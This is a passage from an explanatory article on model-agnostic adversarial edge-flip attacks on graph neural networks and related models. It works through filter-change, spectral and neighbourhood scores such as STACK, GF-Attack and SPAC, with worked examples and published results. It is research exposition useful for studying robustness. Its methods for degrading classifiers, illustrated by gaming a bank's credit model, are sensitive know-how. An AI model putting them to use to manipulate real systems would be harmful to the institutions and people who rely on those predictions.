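# Model-agnostic attacks on graphs: maximising the change in a model's output, and the relaxations that make the search tractable

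## What does it mean to attack a graph without knowing the model?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them, such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by friendships. Machine-learning systems use graphs to make predictions, often to classify every node when the classes of only a few are known. An adversarial attack on such a system is a small, deliberate change to its input that makes its predictions worse. Most published attacks on graphs find this change by using a model, either the one under attack (the victim) or an imitation of it. A model-agnostic attack uses only the graph. It scores possible changes by how much they should disturb any model that spreads information along edges, and searches for the change with the highest score.

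### The graph as a matrix

Take four nodes in a row, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they do not. Graph models usually put 1s on the diagonal as well, which gives every node an edge to itself, called a self-loop. Without it a node would lose its own information each time it took in its neighbours'. For the four-node path the result is

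$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The degree of a node is the sum of its row, so the degrees here are 2, 3, 3 and 2. Since a node with hundreds of neighbours would otherwise swamp the rest, models divide by degree before they use the matrix. The symmetric way of doing so divides the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, or in matrix notation $S = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal:

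$$S\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.41&0&0\\0.41&0.33&0.33&0\\0&0.33&0.33&0.41\\0&0&0.41&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

This degree-normalised matrix is the graph filter. A second common version, $D^{-1}A$, divides each row by its node's degree, so that every row sums to 1. Its second row is then 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, which can be read as probabilities. A walker at node 2 stays there, moves to node 1 or moves to node 3, each with probability 1/3.

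### What the victims compute

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node by repeatedly mixing it with its neighbours' vectors. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it computes

$$H_{\text{next}} = \sigma(S\,H\,W)$$

where $H$ has one row of numbers per node, $W$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The mixing, or message passing, happens in the multiplication by $S$. To see it alone, drop $W$ and $\sigma$, give node 1 of the path the number 1 and give the other nodes 0. After one round the four nodes hold 0.50, 0.41, 0 and 0. After two they hold 0.42, 0.34, 0.14 and 0: something of node 1 has reached node 3, and nothing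 has yet reached node 4. Kipf and Welling's usual model has two layers, so the prediction for a node depends on nodes up to two edges away. One of their test beds was Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven classes, in which they trained on just 20 labelled papers per class.

Other graph models contain no such layers. *node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) sends random walks through the graph and treats each sequence of visited nodes like a sentence. It learns a vector for each node that helps predict which other nodes appear near it on the walks, and a separate classifier can then use those vectors. A simple random walk is equally likely to move to any neighbour, but each step in node2vec also depends on the node visited before the current one. *Analysis of node2vec random walks on networks* (2020) examines this difference mathematically.

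Label propagation is a simpler method still, which spreads known labels along edges on the assumption that neighbours tend to belong to the same class. In one basic form, it holds the known labels fixed and picks values for the remaining nodes that minimise the sum of squared differences across edges. Suppose node 1 of the path belongs to class A (value 0) and node 4 to class B (value 1). The best values for nodes 2 and 3 are then 1/3 and 2/3, so node 3 goes to class B. Deleting the edge 3–4 leaves node 1 as the only labelled node connected to node 3, so node 3's value drops to 0 and it goes to class A. An attacker who knew the two labels could have predicted that switch exactly, but one who saw only the edges could at best have predicted that something near node 3 would change a good deal.

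### Flips, budgets and timing

That deletion is an edge flip, which means adding an absent edge or deleting a present one. The path has six pairs of nodes and therefore six possible single flips. A single flip changes more entries of the filter than of the adjacency matrix. Deleting the edge 2–3 changes two entries of $A$, but it also lowers the degrees of nodes 2 and 3, so it changes eight of the sixteen entries of $S$.

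The budget, written δ, is the maximum number of flips the attacker may make. Even a tiny budget leaves too many options to try them all. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are nearly seven trillion ways to choose two flips. The budget is also a crude measure of stealth. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued that a graph can stay within budget and still look wrong, so they also required its degree distribution to pass a strict statistical test of similarity to the original.

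A poisoning attack alters the graph before the model trains on it, while an evasion attack alters it after training, before the model makes predictions. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still uses this distinction. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that it is less clear for node classification, because the nodes to be classified usually belong to the same graph as the training nodes. An operator who retrains the model will therefore train it on the attacker's edges. An attack that uses no information from the model produces the same flips in both cases, although the damage they do may differ.

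### How much the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much access they assume. *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) sorted earlier work by the attacker's access to the model's parameters (the learned weights), the labels of nodes, queries (submitting inputs to the victim model and reading its outputs) and the model's structure (its type and design). The paper added a fifth level, the strict black-box attack, and introduced an attack for it called STACK.

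| | White-box | Grey-box | Restricted black-box | Black-box | Strict black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Labels | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Queries | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Model structure | yes | limited | limited | no | no |

A grey-box attacker uses the labels to train a surrogate for the unknown victim model. A restricted black-box attacker has no labels but knows the victim's model family, for instance that it is a GNN and not a method based on random walks. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the victim's design and learns by querying it. The columns are therefore not strictly ordered by the attacker's access, since a black-box attacker can make queries that a grey-box attacker cannot.

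Xu and colleagues motivate the last column with the example of a commercial bank whose credit-risk model is built on its lending network and used only by its own staff. A customer trying to get a better score dishonestly cannot inspect or query the model and has no labels. They add that in systems that do accept queries, defenders would notice the probing and block it.

The example makes a good case for assuming no access to the model, but a weaker one for the rest of the setting. The strict black-box attacker still sees the entire graph and may add or remove an edge between any two nodes within the budget, and it is hard to think of a borrower who could do either with a bank's lending records. There is some evidence that seeing the entire graph matters less than one might fear. Zügner and colleagues gave their attack only the part of the graph nearest the target node, and it still did substantial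 harm when that part was a tenth of the whole. But their attacker had labels, so the result does not apply directly to the strict black-box setting.

Papers use the names of these levels less consistently than the table suggests. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* defines a black-box attacker as one without parameters or labels, which covers three of Xu and colleagues' columns. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses "strict black-box" for an attacker who has the true labels of a small set of test nodes and trains a surrogate on them. *Blackknife* (2026) also claims a strict black-box setting, in which the attacker cannot see the victim's gradients, scores or internal representations but builds a surrogate from the structure visible around the nodes under attack. Xu and colleagues' definition is the narrowest of these, since their attacker has no model, labels, queries or surrogate.

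### Why earlier attacks needed a model

Earlier attackers consulted a model to judge whether a flip was useful. The natural measure of success is the victim's error, which is a disagreement between a prediction and a label. Two attacks from 2018 obtained that measure in different ways.

The attack of Zügner and colleagues, Nettack, is grey-box in Xu and colleagues' scheme. Its aim is to get one chosen node misclassified. Computing the true effect of a flip would mean retraining the victim on every candidate graph, so the attacker trains a simplified GCN once, on the clean graph, with the non-linear function removed. Two layers then collapse into the single product $S^2XW$, where $X$ holds the nodes' features and $W$ the weights learned from labelled nodes. For a target node $v$ with current class $c_0$, the score of an altered graph is

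$$\max_{c\neq c_0}\,[S^2XW]_{v,c}-[S^2XW]_{v,c_0}$$

that is, the lead of the best wrong class over the current one. A positive score means that the surrogate misclassifies the node. Nettack tries each permitted change to the edges and features, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats until the budget runs out. It can afford this because the authors derived a formula that updates an entry of $S^2$ in constant time after a flip.

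They tested the attack on Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers in its largest connected part, and allowed two more changes than the target node had neighbours. A GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly when trained on the clean graph, but only 1% after retraining on the altered graph. Adding edges at random from the target to nodes of other classes left 61% correct. The same attack, restricted to edges, cut the accuracy of DeepWalk, a random-walk method that preceded Node2vec, from 82% to 2%, though the surrogate was a GCN. This is only an early hint that some flips hurt models of quite different design, because labels had guided the choice of those flips.

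Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, queried the victim model directly. In their example, which also concerned credit, someone with a poor record might connect on Facebook or LinkedIn with people who have good credit. Their main attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program changes edges one at a time, and the only output it reads from the victim is the predicted class. At the end it receives +1 if the victim misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise.

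The test was deliberately mild, allowing only a single deletion within two edges of the target node. On Cora this lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%, close to the 70.7% reached by trying every permitted deletion. Random deletion lowered it to 78.5%. When the program applied what it had learned to 500 other nodes without further queries, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, a bit more than half of the drop achieved by exhaustive search, which lowered it to 70.8%. These figures are not comparable with Nettack's, which come from several changes per target.

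Both routes remain in use. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses Nettack as one of its two representative attacks. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) divides gradient-based attacks into those that compute gradients (the rates at which a model's error changes as its input changes) in the victim and those that compute them in a surrogate. Neither route works in the strict black-box setting, because the attacker cannot train $W$ in Nettack's formula without labels, and Dai and colleagues' program never receives a reward without queries. Xu and colleagues replace the victim's error with the change in the graph filter, which the attacker can compute from the edges.

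### Norms, eigenvalues and convexity

The Frobenius norm of the difference between two matrices measures how much one has changed into the other. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. When an attacker deletes the edge 2–3 from the path, two entries of $A$ change by 1, so the norm is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Adding or deleting any other single edge gives the same value, so the norm of the change in $A$ does not distinguish important edges from trivial ones.

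Eigenvalues describe what a matrix does when one applies it. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix $M$ if some non-zero vector $v$ satisfies $Mv=\lambda v$, so that $M$ stretches or shrinks $v$ without otherwise altering its direction (a negative λ reverses it). Two nodes with one edge between them, self-loops included, have the filter

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter of the two-node graph leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged and sends (1, −1) to zero, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. One round of message passing therefore preserves what the two nodes have in common and removes their difference. The filter of the four-node path has the eigenvalues 1, 0.73, 0.17 and −0.23, and renumbering the nodes would not change them.

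A convex score would not by itself make an attacker's search easy, because the attacker wants to maximise the change in the output. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set that holds only the numbers 0 and 1 is not, since their midpoint is missing. Edge flips are yes-or-no choices, so they also form a set that is not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its plot never runs below the plot, as with $x^2$. When one minimises a convex function over a convex set, any local minimum is the lowest point overall, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one. This guarantee does not hold for maximising. Between −1 and 2, the function $x^2$ has a peak of height 1 at the left end, and a search that starts near there and climbs will stop at it,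 although the function reaches 4 at the right end.

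## How can a perturbation be scored from the graph alone?

To turn the change in the graph filter into a score, Xu and colleagues had to choose how many rounds of mixing to allow for and which matrix to use, since models differ in how they divide by degree.

### A filter with an adjustable exponent

Their generic graph filter leaves the division by degree open:

$$S = D^{-\alpha}A\,D^{-1+\alpha},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

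The entry of $S$ in row $i$, column $j$ is $1/(d_i^{\alpha}d_j^{1-\alpha})$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and 0 otherwise. At α = 1/2 the nonzero entries are $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, and $S$ is the GCN's filter. At α = 1 they are $1/d_i$, and $S$ is the random-walk matrix $D^{-1}A$. On the four-node path, nodes 1 and 2 have degrees 2 and 3, so the entry in row 1, column 2 is 0.41 in the GCN's filter and 0.50 in the random-walk matrix. The eigenvalues of $S$ are the same for every α and lie between −1 and 1.

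With primes marking the altered graph, the attacker's problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \|(S')^k-S^k\|_F\\ \text{subject to}\quad & A'\ \text{symmetric},\quad A'_{ii}=1,\quad A'_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\quad \|A'-A\|_0\le 2\delta\end{aligned}$$

The last condition is the budget, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries. Each flip changes two entries of $A$, one on each side of the diagonal. The quantity to maximise is the filter change, which Xu and colleagues label L1 (unrelated to the L1 norm). Their preprint squares it, which changes the values but not the ranking.

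### Why the filter must be normalised

With the raw adjacency matrix and $k=1$, every single flip scores $\sqrt{2}$, and any δ flips together score $\sqrt{2\delta}$. All perturbations that use the full budget would therefore tie for the highest score.

Dividing by degree breaks the tie, because a flip changes the degrees of its two endpoints and therefore other entries in their rows and columns. With α = 1/2, deleting the edge 1–2 from the path lowers node 1's degree to 1 and node 2's degree to 2. Node 1's diagonal entry rises from 0.50 to 1, the two entries for the deleted edge fall from 0.41 to 0, node 2's diagonal entry rises from 0.33 to 0.50, and the two entries for the edge 2–3 rise from 0.33 to 0.41. The squared changes add up to 0.622, and the square root of that is 0.789. The same calculation gives 0.558 for deleting 2–3, 0.548 for adding 1–4 and 0.472 for adding 1–3. The two remaining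 flips, deleting 3–4 and adding 2–4, are mirror images of flips already scored.

Cutting off an end node scores higher than cutting the path in half because an edge's entry is $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, which is large when both degrees are small. Deleting an edge between two nodes of degree 100 changes the edge's own entries by only 0.01. In *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) proved a more general bound on the change in a filter, based on the degrees around the altered edges. They concluded that filters are most stable when the altered edges join high-degree nodes and do not cluster around any one node. Xu and colleagues likewise found that on Polblogs, a network of US political blogs, the edges their attack chose tended to have lower-degree endpoints than randomly chosen edges.

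A high score can therefore come from a very local change. When the attacker deletes edge 1–2, about 94% of the squared filter change lies in the row and column of node 1. This deletion also leaves node 1 with no neighbours. Its self-loop keeps the formula well defined, but the preprint assumes for simplicity that no node is isolated. An attacker who enforced that assumption on the altered graph would have to settle for deleting edge 2–3.

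### What the exponent k does

The entry of $S^k$ for two nodes is non-zero exactly when one can reach the other in at most $k$ steps ("at most" because the self-loops let a walk stand still). Raising $k$ therefore extends the comparison from direct neighbours to larger neighbourhoods. These are the scores on the path:

| Flip | α = 1/2, k = 1 | α = 1/2, k = 2 | α = 1/2, k → ∞ | α = 1, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
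| Delete 1–2 | 0.789 | 0.801 | 1.01 | 0.816 |
| Delete 2–3 | 0.558 | 0.560 | 1.01 | 0.577 |
| Add 1–4 | 0.548 | 0.452 | 0.14 | 0.577 |
| Add 1–3 | 0.472 | 0.309 | 0.12 | 0.500 |

Only the deletions keep their scores as $k$ grows. After very many rounds of mixing, $S^k$ depends only on the nodes' degrees and on which nodes can reach each other. Each deletion splits the path in two, whereas the additions leave it connected and only change some degrees. For very large $k$, the score therefore mostly measures whether a flip disconnects the graph.

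Xu and colleagues recommend $k=1$ or $2$ against models that mix over short distances, such as the GCN, and larger values to capture wider patterns. They used $k=1$ in all their main experiments, even though the GCN usually has two layers. Of the values they tried on Cora-ML, 1 and 2 worked best. They connect this with over-smoothing, the tendency of nodes to become indistinguishable after many rounds of mixing.

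A result of Kenlay and colleagues gives some theoretical support for using $k=1$ against deeper models. If the filter changes by some amount in the operator norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector), its $K$-th power changes by at most $K$ times that amount. The operator norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so a flip that changes $S$ only slightly in the Frobenius norm cannot greatly change $S^2$ or $S^3$ in the operator norm.

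### From the filter to the predictions

Changing a matrix is of no use to the attacker unless the predictions change too. The connection is easiest to see in a linear model like Nettack's surrogate, $Z=S^kXW$, with features $X$, learned weights $W$ and a score in $Z$ for each node and class. If the attacker alters the edges while $X$ and $W$ stay fixed, then

$$Z'-Z=\big((S')^k-S^k\big)XW$$

The Frobenius norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so

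$$\|Z'-Z\|_F\;\le\;\|(S')^k-S^k\|_F\;\|XW\|_F$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the graph and the flips. The attacker cannot know the second factor, but flips don't change it, so ranking flips by how much they change the filter also ranks them by this bound on the damage.

It holds only for an evasion attack. If the operator retrains on the altered graph and gets new weights $W'$, the difference in outputs becomes $((S')^k-S^k)XW'+S^kX(W'-W)$, and the change in the filter does not directly limit the last term.

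Even with fixed weights, the inequality gives only an upper bound, so a large bound does not guarantee a large change in the output. In the path example, with $k=1$ and the random-walk matrix, each node's output is the average over itself and its neighbours. Suppose $XW$ holds the values 2, 2, 2 and −3 for the four nodes, where positive means class A and negative means class B. The outputs on the intact path are then 2, 2, 0.33 and −0.5, all with the correct sign.

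Deleting 1–2 and deleting 3–4 have the same filter change, 0.816, and the bound allows each to change the output by up to 3.74. Deleting 1–2 doesn't change the output, because nodes 1 and 2 average equal numbers both before and after the deletion. Deleting 3–4 changes the output by 3.00, but it moves node 3 up to 2 and node 4 down to −3, further into their own classes. Three of the other four flips cause an error, although their filter changes are smaller. Deleting 2–3 (0.577) lowers node 3's output to −0.5, while adding either 1–4 (0.577) or 2–4 (0.500) raises node 4's output to 0.33. An attacker who knew the features could have predicted some of this, and *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (2019) uses the feature matrix alongside the edges.

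There is, I think it is fair to say on the mathematics alone, a better argument for the Frobenius norm than the bound.

If the values in a column of $XW$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared change in the output is exactly the squared filter change. For an attacker who knows nothing about the nodes' contents, the score is therefore an average as well as an upper bound. Real graphs systematically violate the independence assumption. In a citation graph, linked papers tend to share a topic, so the values at the two ends of an edge are usually similar. Deleting such an edge should change the output less than the average suggests, and joining two dissimilar nodes should change it more.

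Kenlay and colleagues' experiments show that the two quantities can be only loosely related. They generated random graphs of 100 nodes from six models, altered 10% of the edges and measured the change in the output of a fixed smoothing filter. One of their strategies chose flips that kept the change in the normalised Laplacian small. (This matrix is the identity minus the filter, here without self-loops, so the two change by the same amount.) The strategy also produced the smallest change in the output on graphs with very uneven degrees, but not on graphs where most nodes had similar degrees. They attribute the second result to a lack of choice, since all the available flips had similar endpoints. They also say their bounds are probably loose in practice.

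### Which models the filter describes

The fit is exact for the simplified GCN, which computes $S^kXW$. An ordinary GCN comes close. The function that replaces negative numbers by zero never increases the distance between two inputs, so for a two-layer GCN with fixed weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ a similar bound survives:

$$\|Z'-Z\|_F\le 2\,\|S'-S\|_F\,\|XW_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F$$

Kenlay and colleagues cover a wider family, in which the filter is a weighted sum of powers of $S$, $\theta_0I+\theta_1S+\dots+\theta_KS^K$. The change in the filter is at most $\sum_k k|\theta_k|$ times the change in $S$, both measured in the operator norm. Only the sum depends on the model, so ranking flips by the change in $S$ ranks their upper bounds for every model in the family. Of the results here, this one comes closest to justifying the term "model-agnostic".

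The ranking of flips by actual damage can still differ between models. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack designed for a low-pass filter, which keeps what neighbours have in common and damps their differences, will do badly against a model that uses nearly all of both. Their own score becomes low-pass when $k$ is large. The path's third eigenvalue, 0.17, falls below 0.001 when raised to the fourth power, so a flip's effect on that part of the filter barely changes the score. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) also treats models as filters, but it gives each model a corresponding filter and constructs its attack for five of them.

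Random-walk methods fit the filter description with some qualifications. The $k$th power of $D^{-1}A$ gives the probabilities of moving between nodes in $k$ steps, but node2vec chooses each step using the previous node as well, then trains its vectors on the walks. In label propagation, the effect of an edge flip also depends on where the labels are, which the filter does not include.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) fits badly. In its simplest form it adds up the vectors of a node and its neighbours without dividing by degree, so its filter is the raw adjacency matrix. No value of α produces that matrix, because the two exponents in the generic filter always add up to −1. Over two rounds of mixing the raw matrix does distinguish between flips, but it ranks them quite differently:

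| Flip | Normalised filter (α = 1/2), k = 2 | Raw adjacency matrix, k = 2 | Pairs of nodes whose distance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 1–2 | 0.801 | 3.46 | 3 |
| Delete 2–3 | 0.560 | 3.74 | 4 |
| Add 1–4 | 0.452 | 3.74 | 1 |
| Add 1–3 | 0.309 | 4.00 | 2 |

The flip that scores highest under the normalised filter scores lowest under the raw matrix, and vice versa. The raw matrix doesn't divide by degree, so well-connected nodes pass on a change at full strength to all their neighbours.

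Graph attention networks pose a different difficulty because they learn how much weight each node gives to each neighbour, and these weights depend on the features. Xu and colleagues cite them among the models that use the symmetric filter, but that filter cannot represent learned weights. If a node weights all its neighbours equally, its row of the attention matrix is the same as its row of $D^{-1}A$. Otherwise a new edge may receive almost no weight or nearly all of it, and the degrees of its endpoints do not determine which.

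Graph transformers let every node attend to every other, whether or not they share an edge. Many of them receive the graph through additional inputs. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked five such models in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*. One of them, Graphormer, adds a learned number to each attention score according to the shortest-path distance between the two nodes. The last column of the table counts how many of these distances each flip changes on the path, including those that become infinite. By this count, deleting 2–3 now ranks first, and adding 1–3 ranks above adding 1–4. GRIT, another of the five, is much closer to the generic filter because it takes powers of the random-walk matrix as input.

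This does not make graph transformers safe from edge flips. Foth and colleagues found that altering 2% of the edges by injecting nodes could halve a model's accuracy. Their attacks had full access to the model and were tailored to its design, so the result leaves open whether a filter score would find equally harmful flips.

### Is the score independent of the architecture?

The attacker can compute the score without knowing the architecture, but it may not pick out the right flips for every architecture. The score varies even within the generic family. With the GCN's filter, deleting edge 2–3 scores slightly higher than adding edge 1–4, but with the random-walk matrix the two tie. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that different values of α can lead to different solutions, which is one reason STACK maximises a bound that depends only on the eigenvalues.

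One of their experiments tests the filter change fairly directly. They maximised it by flipping up to 10% of the edges of Cora-ML with a projected gradient method, which takes a step uphill and then returns to the nearest point within the budget. They measured the damage by macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. The attack lowered macro-F1 by 4.22% for the GCN, against 1.97% for random flips. The drops were 4.28% and 4.10% for label propagation, and 5.33% and 6.37% for node2vec, where the attack did less damage than random flips. The last two differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so on this evidence the attack has a clear advantage only against the GCN, the model that the filter describes best.

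However, the problem may be the search rather than the score. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the method's use of fractional edges. STACK, which uses a different search and targets the eigenvalue bound, beat random flips against all three models.

STACK also did better than random flips against GIN, despite the mismatch in normalisation. The task was to classify whole graphs, with up to 20% of the edges altered. STACK lowered macro-F1 by 13.53% on Proteins, a set of protein graphs, against 9.05% for random flips, and by 39.90% against 32.76% on Enzymes, a second such set. But an attack designed for DeepWalk nearly matched it on Proteins, at 13.44%. Choosing edges between the most central nodes did slightly better than STACK on Enzymes, at 40.25%, as one would expect with the raw adjacency matrix. The same rule did worse than random flips on Proteins, at 8.00%, so the raw adjacency matrix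 cannot fully explain the results.

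## Which other model-free scores exist, and what does each assume?

The filter change measures how a flip affects the whole graph and ignores the nodes' features. From 2019 onwards, other researchers proposed scores that include these features, focus on one target node, or suit attackers who cannot change the edges. None of these scores requires the victim model's parameters or outputs. Each relies instead on an assumption about what makes a graph model fail, and the experiments support some of these assumptions much better than others.

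### Eigenvalues combined with features

GF-Attack (short for graph filter attack) comes from *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, by Heng Chang and colleagues. Its premise is that graph models tend to produce node vectors of low rank, which means that a few patterns across the nodes account for nearly all of their content. If a change to the graph makes the vectors harder to approximate in this way, the argument goes, it has lowered their quality. The loss is therefore the error of a low-rank approximation:

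$$\|h(S')X-h(S')_T\,X\|_F^2$$

Here $h(S')$ is the victim's filter on the altered graph (in general a sum of powers of $S'$), and $h(S')_T$ is its approximation with only $T$ eigenvalues. GF-Attack maximises an upper bound on this error,

$$\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lambda_i'^2\;\cdot\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\|u_i^{\top}X\|_2^2$$

where the eigenvalues $\lambda_i'$ of $h(S')$ run from largest to smallest and the $u_i$ are their eigenvectors. The first sum measures how strongly the filter transmits the patterns that the approximation leaves out. The second measures how much of the features lies in those patterns. In their experiments Chang and colleagues left out the 128 smallest eigenvalues, so the score depends on those 128 and disregards the leading ones.

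Unlike the filter change, this score does not compare the altered graph with the original. For a GCN with $K$ layers, GF-Attack replaces $\lambda_i'^2$ by $(\hat\lambda_i+1)^{2K}$, where the $\hat\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the degree-normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops. On the four-node path these are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. With two layers and $T=2$, the first sum is $0.5^4+0^4$, or about 0.06. Adding the edge 1–4, which closes the path into a ring, raises it to 1. Deleting 2–3 lowers it to 0, because the filter for two separate pairs of nodes has rank two, which makes the approximation exact. An attacker following this score would therefore prefer leaving the path unchanged to deleting 2–3, although that deletion has the second-highest filter change at $k=2$.

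The features may also matter less than the formula suggests. The published algorithm decomposes the clean filter once, then makes a first-order estimate of how each candidate flip shifts the eigenvalues, but it lists no such update for the eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors stay fixed, the second sum is the same for every flip and cannot affect the ranking. The exact error avoids this because it multiplies each eigenvalue by the feature content of its eigenvector before summing.

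GF-Attack also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's model family. The GCN version raises $\hat\lambda+1$ to a power, while the DeepWalk version averages the first $K$ powers of $\hat\lambda$ and divides by the smallest degree in the graph. For LINE, which learns node vectors directly from the edges, $K$ is 1. But the attacker does not need to know the victim's exact depth. Chang and colleagues attacked GCNs and simplified GCNs of two to five layers using filters of different orders, and order five did best in most cases, whatever the victim's depth.

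GF-Attack uses the clean graph to score each possible flip of a pair that includes the target node, then makes the highest-scoring flips, as many as the budget allows. It does not rescore after each flip, so it may pick two high-scoring flips that duplicate each other.

The main test, on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, allowed one flip per target. On Cora, GF-Attack lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 80.2% by 7.6 percentage points. A random flip lowered it by 1.9 points, and Dai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack lowered it by 5.2. GF-Attack did the most damage in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and victim. An attack specific to DeepWalk did better by a point or less in the other two, where DeepWalk was the victim. When the victim was LINE on Cora, choosing edges by degree lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, close to GF-Attack's 13.3.

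### The distance between two sets of eigenvalues

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, returned to comparing the graph before and after, and dropped both the features and the eigenvectors. Their attack, SPAC, maximises

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\lambda_i-\lambda_i')^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ are the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian before and after the attack, each list in increasing order. Without self-loops, the path's are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The rationale is that a graph filter multiplies the part of the signal along each eigenvector by some function of the eigenvalue. In the usual first-order approximation of a GCN that function is $1-\lambda$, and the multipliers therefore change by exactly as much as the eigenvalues do. The attacker needs only the edges, which makes this a strict black-box score.

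The score separates the flips on the path poorly. Deleting edge 1–2 detaches an end node, deleting 2–3 halves the path, and adding 1–4 closes it into a ring, yet all three score 0.71. Adding 1–3 scores 0.38.

Two flips can change the filter while leaving the spectral distance at 0. Suppose the attacker deletes 1–2 and adds 1–4. The graph is again a path, now in the order 2–3–4–1, so its eigenvalues are unchanged. But node 1 has moved to the other end, and the filter change (with $k=1$ and the GCN's filter) is 0.86, higher than for any single flip. Large irregular graphs will rarely allow such a perfect exchange, but eigenvalues do not depend on which node sits where, and a node's class may depend on that. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that SPAC does not control the eigenvectors, which also affect the filter.

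SPAC searches by letting edge flips take fractional values, running 100 steps of gradient ascent, and then sampling flips using those values as probabilities. The gradient formula fails when two eigenvalues coincide, as they can in symmetric graphs such as the four-node ring, which has the eigenvalue 1 twice. Lin and colleagues therefore add very small random noise to the adjacency matrix.

SPAC-approx, a version that needs less computation, tracks only the 128 lowest and 64 highest eigenvalues. The low ones reflect how easily the graph separates into clusters, and the high ones correspond to patterns that vary sharply across edges. SPAC-approx recomputes these eigenvalues exactly every tenth step and estimates their changes in between.

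The victim in every test was a two-layer GCN with 20 labelled nodes per class. The attacker could flip a number of node pairs equal to 5% of the graph's edge count. For poisoning, the GCN was trained on the altered graph but classified nodes in the clean one. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test nodes that the GCN misclassified, with evasion before the slash and poisoning after it. DICE is a heuristic that uses labels to delete edges within classes and add edges between them.

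| | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random flips | 18.9 / 18.9 | 30.1 / 30.9 | 15.3 / 12.6 | 28.0 / 27.7 |
| GF-Attack | 19.8 / 19.5 | 31.1 / 30.6 | 17.9 / 20.2 | 33.3 / 33.4 |
| DICE | 20.5 / 20.7 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 32.9 / 30.6 |
| SPAC | 22.0 / 22.2 | 31.4 / 33.8 | 21.2 / 23.4 | 35.4 / 47.8 |

SPAC came first in every test except poisoning on Polblogs. Most of its effects were modest, and the largest by far was a 20-point jump on Blogcatalog, a social network. The comparison with GF-Attack is not quite fair, because GF-Attack picks flips for one target at a time, whereas this test counted errors across the graph.

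Better evidence for the spectral distance comes from a different experiment, in which Lin and colleagues added it to the objectives of five attacks that use a model's loss or prediction scores. The misclassification rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. On Cora, for example, it rose from 23.7% to 25.5% for an attack that maximises the victim model's own loss. So the spectral distance seems to identify harmful flips that the loss alone misses. Lin and colleagues tested only GCNs, so it is unclear whether this holds for other kinds of model.

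### Changing who is near the target

A score need not involve a filter at all. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, assume only that a node's vector reflects which nodes are near it. Their attack, TANDIS, does not know the victim's task either, which may be to classify nodes or to predict missing edges. It maximises the distortion of the target's neighbourhood:

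$$\delta = 1-\frac{|N\cap N'|}{|N\cup N'|}$$

where $N$ is the set of nodes within $k$ steps of the target before the attack and $N'$ the same set afterwards. The fraction is the share of nodes common to both sets, so δ is 0 if the neighbourhood is unchanged and 1 if the attack has replaced it entirely.

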